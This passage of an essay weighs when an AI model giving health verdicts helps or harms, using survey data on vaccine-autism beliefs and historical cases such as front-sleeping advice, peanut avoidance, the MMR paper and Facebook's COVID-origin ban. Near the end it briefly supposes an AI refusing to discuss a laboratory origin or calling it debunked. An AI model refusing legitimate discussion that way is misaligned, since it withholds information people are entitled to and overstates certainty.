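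These counts are all slightly off because someone who says "probably false" can move in either direction, so it may be better to treat such answers as partial belief. Suppose the four answers, from "definitely true" to "definitely false", mean that a person gives the truth a 5%, 30%, 70% or 95% chance, which makes the average 67%. If a verdict moves everyone the same fraction of the way toward certainty, the AI has to be right more than 67% of the time when *H* equals *B*, and more than 86% when *H* is three times *B*. The four percentages are guesses, but the result is close to the middle row of the table.

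These thresholds suit a general policy. For the vaccine question alone, the lower single-question thresholds of 50% and 75% apply, no matter how we count the "probably" answers.

### After the CDC changed its web page

Until November 2025, the CDC, the most prominent official source on vaccines and autism, correctly told readers that studies had shown no link between the two. On November 19, it began telling them that the evidence doesn't justify saying that vaccines don't cause autism, because research hasn't ruled out a link. The CDC also now alleges that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. No new evidence had overturned the earlier research.

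*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), a study led by the social psychologist Robert Böhm, tested how the new wording affects readers. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the researchers divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, which saw the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text judged vaccines riskier, were less willing to get recommended vaccinations and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar regardless of their politics.

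This study resembles a trial that the chatbot research lacks, in which some people get a verdict and others hear that nobody knows. It suggests that withholding a well-supported verdict can do harm. But the CDC's text, in which the agency accuses authorities of ignoring evidence, is worse than a neutral list of views. The study also measured intentions rather than vaccinations, and intentions can fade, as they did in one of the HPV chatbot trials.

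Polls show no comparable change in the country as a whole. In KFF's polls, 25% of adults in April 2025 and 26% in May 2026 said the autism claim was probably or definitely true, a difference well within the margin of error. The share who were very confident that the MMR vaccine is safe for children rose from 48% in January 2026 to 53% in May. Simpson (2026), in *New poll on vaccines and autism*, reports that 68% of adults rejected the link in an August 2026 poll, slightly more than the 65% in Annenberg's survey a year earlier, though the questions may have differed.

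The clearest decline came before the CDC acted. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people who rejected the link fell from 74% in June 2021 to 65% in August 2025. The entire drop was in the share who answered "definitely false", which fell from 47% to 38%.

One likely reason for the small effect is that few people knew about the new page. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance From AMA Than CDC* describes a poll of 1,006 adults taken within a week of the change. Half weren't sure what the page said, 20% correctly picked the new statement, and 19% picked the old one. The near-even split between the two statements is about what we would expect if everyone who picked one had guessed.

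Official statements in favor of vaccines also reach people slowly. Kennedy, the health secretary, told parents on August 2, 2026 to vaccinate their children against measles. *About 1 in 3 Americans Say RFK Jr. Recommends Measles Vaccine* (Rozansky, 2026) reports a survey that began two days later, in which only 31% of adults knew he recommended it, up from 23% a year earlier. An AI has an advantage over a web page or a speech because it answers people when they want to know. It could also spread the CDC's new wording much further than the CDC's web page does, if it treats the CDC as a reliable source.

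The November poll also asked people which of the two CDC statements was closer to their own view.

| Party | No link | Link not ruled out | Not sure | Threshold if *H* = 3*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 74% | 14% | 12% | 90% |
| Independents and others | 52% | 27% | 21% | 76% |
| Republicans | 33% | 48% | 19% | 60% |
| All adults | 52% | 30% | 18% | 76% |

The last column counts only people who chose "no link" as holding the true belief. Many of the others may doubt that vaccines cause autism but think that scientists can't rule it out. With that caveat, a correct verdict could help more than twice as many Republicans as Democrats, if Republicans are as willing to listen to it.

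### Why chatbot users believe more vaccine myths

In a May 2026 poll, KFF asked how often people use "artificial intelligence (AI) tools or chatbots" to find health information and advice. Of those who do so at least weekly, 35% said it was probably or definitely true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never do. This result seems to count against AI. Frequent users were also more likely to believe other myths about measles and mRNA vaccines.

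The weekly users were a fifth of the sample, or about 500 people, so by a rough calculation the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. KFF found that the relationship remained significant after it controlled for factors including age, race and ethnicity, education and party, but it did not publish the size of the adjusted gap.

Chatbots would have to mislead people on an implausible scale to explain the whole gap. Suppose that without chatbots, 20% of weekly users would have believed the myth, the same share as among people who never ask AI about health. To raise that share to 35%, chatbots would have had to persuade 15 of every 80 users who would otherwise have rejected the myth, even if they corrected nobody. At the 20% adoption rate used earlier, about 94% of those 80 would have had to ask about vaccines and autism and get a wrong verdict, but the models tested on vaccine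 misconceptions were right 93% of the time. Chatbots may still account for part of the gap, because repeated conversations might persuade more people than this assumes, and vague answers could raise doubts without stating anything false.

The steady national figures can't rule this out. Weekly use of AI for health information rose from 13% of adults in June 2024 to 20% in May 2026. Even if chatbots caused the whole 15-point gap, this growth in use would have raised belief in the myth by only about one point nationally, too little for a poll to detect.

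A second explanation is that people who already doubt vaccines turn to chatbots. They may distrust doctors, or want to ask a question they expect a doctor to dismiss. A Johns Hopkins survey of more than 2,900 adults, described in Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026), found that people hesitant about the MMR vaccine were more likely to get health guidance from influencers and alternative health newsletters. People who relied on physicians were the least likely to be hesitant. Like KFF's survey, this one can't show whether the hesitancy or the choice of source came first.

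Some other trait could also produce both the belief and the habit. Anxious parents may search everywhere for answers and come across more false claims. People who spend a lot of time online may use both chatbots and social media. KFF found an even larger gap for social media, where 37% of weekly users believed the autism claim, compared with 16% of people who never use it for health. KFF's listed controls for this comparison don't include social media use or having a trusted doctor. Careless answers could contribute too, since someone who picks options at random will report both more AI use and more belief in myths than most people. KFF removed 39 people who failed its quality checks, but such checks don't catch every careless respondent.

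Selection and shared traits seem more likely than deception to explain most of the gap, but a survey taken at a single time can't confirm this. A better study would first record the beliefs of people who rarely use AI for health, then randomly give half of them free access and encouragement to use it. If chatbots mislead people, the encouraged group should believe more myths than the other group six months later. If frequent users already held such beliefs, the two groups' beliefs should stay similar, and people who believed myths in the first survey should be quicker to take up AI. With participants' permission, researchers could also read the conversations to see who asked about vaccines and what the AI answered.

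Such a study would have to be large. If encouragement led an extra 30% of people to use AI regularly, and using it changed the beliefs of 5% of those people in the same direction, the groups would differ by only 1.5 percentage points. A simple comparison would need about 13,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Measuring belief on a 100-point scale before and after would reduce the number needed.

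If the second explanation is right, the finding supports the symmetry objection. Baseline accuracy would be about 65% among weekly users and 80% among people who never ask AI about health. With *H* at three times *B*, the threshold is 85% for weekly users and 92% for people who never ask. AI would be reaching the group with more people who need correcting, which would ease the earlier worry that believers in a myth are the least likely to ask about it.

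### How many people rely on AI, and how often they check

Estimates of how many people use AI for health depend on the question asked. In May 2026, 29% of adults told KFF that they used it for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Another 31% said they used it occasionally. But KFF's polling dashboard reports that only 32% had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, so some "occasional" users apparently hadn't done so in that time. People most often looked up symptoms or general information about a condition, and the most common reason was wanting a quick answer.

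Few adults trust AI to provide reliable health information, but most of those who have used it for this purpose do. In May, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether health information from AI was true or false, compared with 80% for information from a doctor. This confidence may be misplaced, since people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues readily kept following an AI that was wrong.

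There is less survey data on how often people check what AI tells them. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites KFF's March 2026 poll, in which about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a doctor or other professional. The other 58% weren't necessarily checking the AI's answer, since many may have had an appointment anyway. KFF's more detailed questions about checking cover only social media. Of people who get health information there, 9% said they follow up with a professional every time, and 56% said they rarely or never check a government health website.

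If checking an AI's verdicts removes more wrong beliefs than correct ones, it lowers the accuracy the AI needs. In the most favorable case, everyone who follows up with a professional drops a wrong verdict and keeps a correct one, so only 42% of the people who adopt a wrong verdict keep it. With baseline accuracy at 72% and *H* three times *B*, the accuracy the AI needs then falls from 89% to 76%.

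Not everyone can easily check an AI's answer with a doctor. In KFF's May poll, 16% of adults said they had no doctor or other provider they trusted to answer questions about their health, and these adults were more likely than others to believe vaccine myths. About one in five people who ask AI about health say that trouble getting or affording care is a major reason. For some of them, AI has taken the place of a doctor, so its mistakes may go uncorrected.

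## Historical cases of mass advice, right and wrong

AI assistants are too new for anyone to have tracked the effects of their errors over decades. But doctors, baby books, journals and social networks gave millions of people the same advice long before ChatGPT did, and researchers have measured the effects of some of that advice.

### Infant sleep position

From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, many doctors told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Sleeping in this position raises the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traced the advice through 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain and compared it with the evidence at the time.

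Until the mid-1950s, nearly all the texts favored laying babies on their back or side. The American pediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and the front in the 1956 edition. He later justified the change by saying that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might get a flattened head. The choking theory was plausible, but nobody had tested it. Spock's book sold about 50 million copies, according to *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*.

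An earlier warning came in 1944, when a pathologist in New York State reported that two-thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at the time slept in other positions. A brief campaign against front sleeping followed. In 1945, another doctor covered babies' faces with blankets, found that they still got enough oxygen, and complained that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty.

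Two later studies, published in 1965 and 1970, compared babies who had died with healthy ones. Taken together, they show that front sleeping roughly tripled the odds of SIDS compared with back sleeping. But nobody combined them then, and the next study of sleeping position didn't appear until 1986. Britain's national "Back to Sleep" campaign began in November 1991, 21 years after the evidence became statistically significant.

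Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the advice caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 across the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. The estimate for England and Wales is crude because it assumes that, without the advice, the death rate throughout that period would have been as low as it was just after the campaign.

Once doctors reversed the advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, SIDS fell by 50% to 70% in many countries. *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) cautions that some of the later decline in the United States may reflect changes in how officials classified deaths. But the initial drop was fast and came as parents stopped laying babies face down.

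Parents apparently took decades to adopt the mistaken advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, but only a few years to adopt the correction. In a London study from 1958 to 1961, 11% of healthy babies usually slept on their fronts. By 1987 to 1989, the figure was 58% in Avon, in the west of England. In a study of three English regions from 1993 to 1995, it was 3%. These studies covered different places, and some had few babies.

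Doctors gave both the wrong and the correct advice through the same channel, and the correct advice spread at least as well, as we would expect if the symmetry objection is right. But the correction could protect only later babies, not those who had already died.

### How popularity hid the harm

The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts also became harder to test as more parents followed it. When front sleeping was normal, the parents who still put babies on their backs tended to be from groups at higher risk of SIDS for other reasons, so back sleeping looked more dangerous than it was. In studies from before the advice changed, front sleeping was associated with roughly three times the odds of death. In later studies, when higher-risk families were the ones still using the front position, it was associated with seven times the odds.

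Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect and warn that it could completely hide a smaller harm. If advice raises the risk of death by half, but the families who follow it started with a third less risk than the families who ignore it, both groups will have the same death rate. A simple comparison will then show no harm.

This gives some support to premise 4 of the argument from scale. If careful people adopt a verdict first, harmful advice will look safer than it is and helpful advice will look better than it is, so errors may last longer. The effect isn't specific to AI. A randomized trial avoids it, but nobody could ethically assign babies to sleep in a position that might kill them.

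### Whether doctors should have kept quiet

Withholding the advice would have been better in 1956, because most parents were already avoiding the front position, but it would have been disastrous in 1991. The audience was large both times, so its size can't explain the difference.

In this case, misleading a family does about as much harm as correcting one does good, since moving a baby onto its front raises the risk by as much as moving it off its front lowers it. By the earlier rule for a single question, doctors therefore needed to be only a little more than 50% sure of their advice. A doctor who found the choking theory convincing might have thought they easily met that threshold. But doctors had not examined the evidence carefully, and their reach should have prompted them to. The effort of combining two published studies would have been very small compared with the harm of 12 deaths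 a week.

### Peanuts

Advice to avoid peanuts also came from a plausible theory. Britain in 1998 and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) in 2000 recommended that children at high risk of allergy not eat peanuts before they turned three. *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction* compares the AAP's statements and lists "no evidence presented" beside this delay. According to Skyscape, a publisher of medical references, the approach came partly from studies in which babies given special formula and kept off allergenic foods for longer developed less eczema. Those results are some evidence, but they concern eczema rather than peanut allergy.

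*Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* estimates that 0.4% of American children had a peanut allergy in 1999 and about 2% in 2010. We can't blame the whole increase on the advice, which covered only high-risk children and was itself a response to rising rates. The AAP withdrew it in 2008, saying there was no convincing evidence that delay protected children, and Britain did the same in 2009.

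Neither body was yet telling parents to do the opposite. But researchers had noticed that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Jewish children in Israel, where many babies eat a peanut snack called Bamba. To test whether the snack was the reason, Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues recruited 640 babies aged 4 to 10 months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both for the LEAP trial (*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, 2015). They assigned half the babies to eat peanut products regularly until age five and the other half to avoid them.

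| Skin test for peanut at the start | Allergic at age five after avoiding peanut | Allergic at age five after eating peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| Both groups together | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Avoiding peanuts led to about 14 extra allergies per 100 high-risk babies, based on the combined figures in *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*. The trial left out babies with a strong skin reaction, who were probably allergic already.

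### What happened after the advice changed

*Real-World LEAP Implementation* (Koplin, Soriano and Peters, 2022) reports that when experts dropped the old advice to delay peanut, around 2008, Australian parents began feeding it only slightly earlier, and most still avoided it for the whole first year. In 2016, new guidelines told parents to introduce peanut before age one. The share who did so rose from 28% in 2007–2011 to 88% in 2018–2019.

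Of these cases, this one comes closest to comparing withholding a verdict with stating one. When experts only stopped recommending avoidance, most parents continued it. The wide publicity for the LEAP results must have contributed to the later change, but the difference is large.

It doesn't follow that doctors should have recommended early feeding in 2008. They had a striking comparison between two countries, and the trial that could settle the question was already enrolling babies. Withholding a verdict while a trial is running is reasonable, as in the earlier example of a new drug, although in this case the answer took several years.

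The effect on allergy rates is less clear than the trial suggests. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025) used American medical records and found that peanut allergy diagnoses in children under three fell from 0.79% to 0.45% after the guidance changed. David Hill, who led the study, estimates that the change has spared at least 40,000 children, according to Michigan Public's *Reversing peanut advice prevented tens of thousands of allergy cases, researchers say* (2025).

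In Melbourne, where researchers tested the babies themselves instead of counting diagnoses, the rate of peanut allergy fell only from 3.1% to 2.6%. *Association Between Earlier Introduction of Peanut and Prevalence of Peanut Allergy* (2022) reports that this difference could easily be chance. Koplin and colleagues had earlier calculated that feeding babies peanut early might prevent 44% to 64% of cases. One possible reason is that ordinary parents give smaller and less frequent servings than the parents in LEAP did.

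The American decline is larger even though fewer American parents seem to have followed the advice. Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which about 59% of parents had given their baby peanut by age one. It also reports that diagnoses of milk allergy fell by almost half, although the 2017 guidelines were about peanut. Something else, such as doctors diagnosing allergies more carefully, probably explains part of the American decline.

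The trial gives good evidence that early feeding protects high-risk babies, but nobody knows how many allergies the old advice caused or how many the new advice has prevented.

### The 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine

In February 1998, the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues. It described 12 children with bowel and developmental problems, and reported that parents or doctors had linked the problems to the MMR vaccine in eight cases. The paper said it had not proved a link. But at a press conference, Wakefield recommended giving the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines separately, and newspapers covered the story for years.

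A study of twelve children can't show whether a vaccine causes autism, but larger studies soon tested the idea. A Danish study published in 2002 followed more than half a million children and found no higher rate of autism among those who had been vaccinated.

In 2004, the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had received money through lawyers who were preparing a case against the vaccine's makers, and ten of the paper's authors withdrew its interpretation. *The Lancet* did not retract the paper until February 2010, days after Britain's medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly.

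National Health Service statistics show that 92% of two-year-olds in England had received the MMR vaccine in 1995–96, but only 80% had in 2003–04. At the lower rate, nearly 70,000 more children from a single year's births went unvaccinated than would have at the earlier rate. Coverage then rose to 88% around the time of the retraction and 91% in 2011–12, so most of the recovery came before the retraction. The large studies, Deer's reporting and the passing of time may all have helped.

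Some of the harm from the paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism came years later. A measles outbreak around Swansea, in Wales, led to about 1,200 reported cases and one death between 2012 and 2013. Many of those infected were older children and teenagers who had missed the vaccine when they were younger. About a quarter of American adults still think the link is at least probably real, even though the paper was retracted.

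Unlike the advice on sleep and peanuts, this error never became official advice. British health authorities recommended the MMR vaccine throughout, so a correct verdict from a trusted source did not prevent the fall in vaccination. That verdict may well have limited the fall, since four-fifths of children still got the vaccine at the lowest point.

Many journalists came closer to withholding a verdict, presenting both sides without saying which had better evidence. When researchers at Cardiff University surveyed the British public in 2002, about half thought the evidence was evenly balanced. The survey doesn't prove that news coverage caused this, but it is what we would expect if people take a list of views as a report on the evidence. *The Lancet*, though, would have done better to hold back, because it gave a new claim with very thin evidence the authority of a leading journal.

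### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

On February 8, 2021, Facebook said it would remove more false claims about COVID-19 from its apps, including the claim that the virus was man-made. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*, the company said that health organizations it had consulted, including the World Health Organization, had "debunked" the claim.

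Facebook's ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made lasted 15 weeks. On May 26, 2021, Facebook updated *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) to say it would stop removing the claim "in light of ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) notes that the change came as President Biden ordered an inquiry into the virus's origin. Earlier that month, 18 scientists had written in *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained possible.

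Those scientists were asking whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory, which a natural virus could also do, while Facebook had banned the claim that the virus was man-made. American intelligence agencies later disagreed about where the outbreak began, but most judged, with low confidence, that the virus had not been genetically engineered. The claim that Facebook banned may therefore be false, but the company was wrong to treat the question as settled.

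Facebook also went beyond stating a verdict by removing posts that claimed the virus was man-made. It could instead have attached a note that most experts doubted the claim, and readers could then have judged the post and the note together. Removing the posts kept people from seeing the other side, which is what Mill objected to. If any user had a good argument that the virus was man-made, the ban made it harder for others to find and answer.

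No one seems to have measured the ban's effect on people's beliefs or on research. Scientists could still publish in journals and newspapers, and the call for an investigation grew while the ban was in force, so the direct effect on the debate may have been small. The ban may have done more damage to trust. In August 2024, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that the Biden administration had pressed the company to remove some COVID-19 content. The Australian Computer Society quotes him as regretting some of the company's choices "with the benefit of hindsight and new information".

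An AI could make the same mistake by refusing to discuss a laboratory origin, or by calling it debunked. In early 2021, it could instead have said that most virologists doubted the virus was engineered, but that nobody knew how the outbreak had started. That answer gives a hedged verdict on the first claim and none on the second, and it would have needed little revision since.

### How the four cases compare

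| Case | Size of the error | Time to correction | Who found it | Would withholding have been better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front sleeping | At least 50,000 deaths | 21 years from adequate evidence to Britain's campaign | Epidemiologists | Yes in 1956, no by 1991 |
| Peanut avoidance | 14 extra allergies per 100 high-risk babies who avoided peanut | 8 years to withdraw the US advice, 15 to the LEAP trial | Allergy researchers | Yes in 2000, no after the trial |
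| MMR paper | Vaccination in England down by 12 points at worst | 12 years to retraction | Epidemiologists and a journalist | Yes for the journal, no for health officials |
| Facebook's ban | Not measured | 15 weeks | Scientists and others outside Facebook | Yes on the virus's origin |

Facebook corrected its error fastest, although another error in the table did more harm. Facebook was fastest because it could change a single rule by itself, whereas doctors had to notice old studies, agree on what they meant and reach every new parent.

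People who followed the advice could not easily tell that it was wrong. Most babies who slept on their fronts survived, and a parent whose child developed a peanut allergy couldn't know whether eating peanuts earlier would have prevented it. Researchers found these errors by comparing large groups, which required people who had behaved differently.

If Israeli parents had also kept peanuts from their babies, nobody would have seen the tenfold difference that led to the trial. This case is the best historical support for the worry that one adviser could make errors last longer. If a single AI had persuaded nearly every parent in the world to avoid peanuts, that difference would have disappeared. At the 20% adoption rate used earlier, though, there would still have been plenty of parents to compare.

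The cases also differ in how completely people abandoned the error. Front sleeping almost vanished in England within a few years, while the belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism has lasted for decades. One reason may be that each year's new parents never followed the old sleep advice and hear the new advice from the start. People can hold the vaccine belief at any stage of life and pass it on to new parents. Sleep advice also has no organized opponents. Even so, the correction is incomplete in the United States. Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024) report in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* that a fifth of mothers there still don't put their young babies to sleep on their backs.

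### Why these cases may mislead

Four famous cases can't show how often mass advice is wrong. People write histories of advice that killed babies, not of advice that was right from the start and is now taken for granted. This makes mass advice look worse than it is, but the histories also leave out errors that nobody has discovered, which makes it look better. A fairer test would be to count how many of the recommendations in, say, a 1980 pediatric textbook still stand.

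Doctors offer advice to every parent, including those who never asked, and they may repeat it at each visit, while an AI mostly answers people who come with a question. A wrong answer from an AI may therefore reach fewer people, but a correction will also reach fewer.

Books and doctors disagreed more than copies of one AI would. Throughout the years when many books recommended front sleeping, others recommended the side or back, and one warned in 1966 that the danger of suffocation was "not sufficiently remote to justify it". This disagreement kept some babies safe, but the wrong advice continued. Parents had no way to tell which book was right, and for years nobody combined the two studies that could have shown them.

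If someone had asked an AI in 1975 how a baby should sleep, it might well have repeated Spock's advice, since so many other books gave it. A more careful AI might have found the studies from 1965 and 1970 and combined them in minutes. Researchers could test which is more likely by training a model only on text from before 1975 and asking it the same question.
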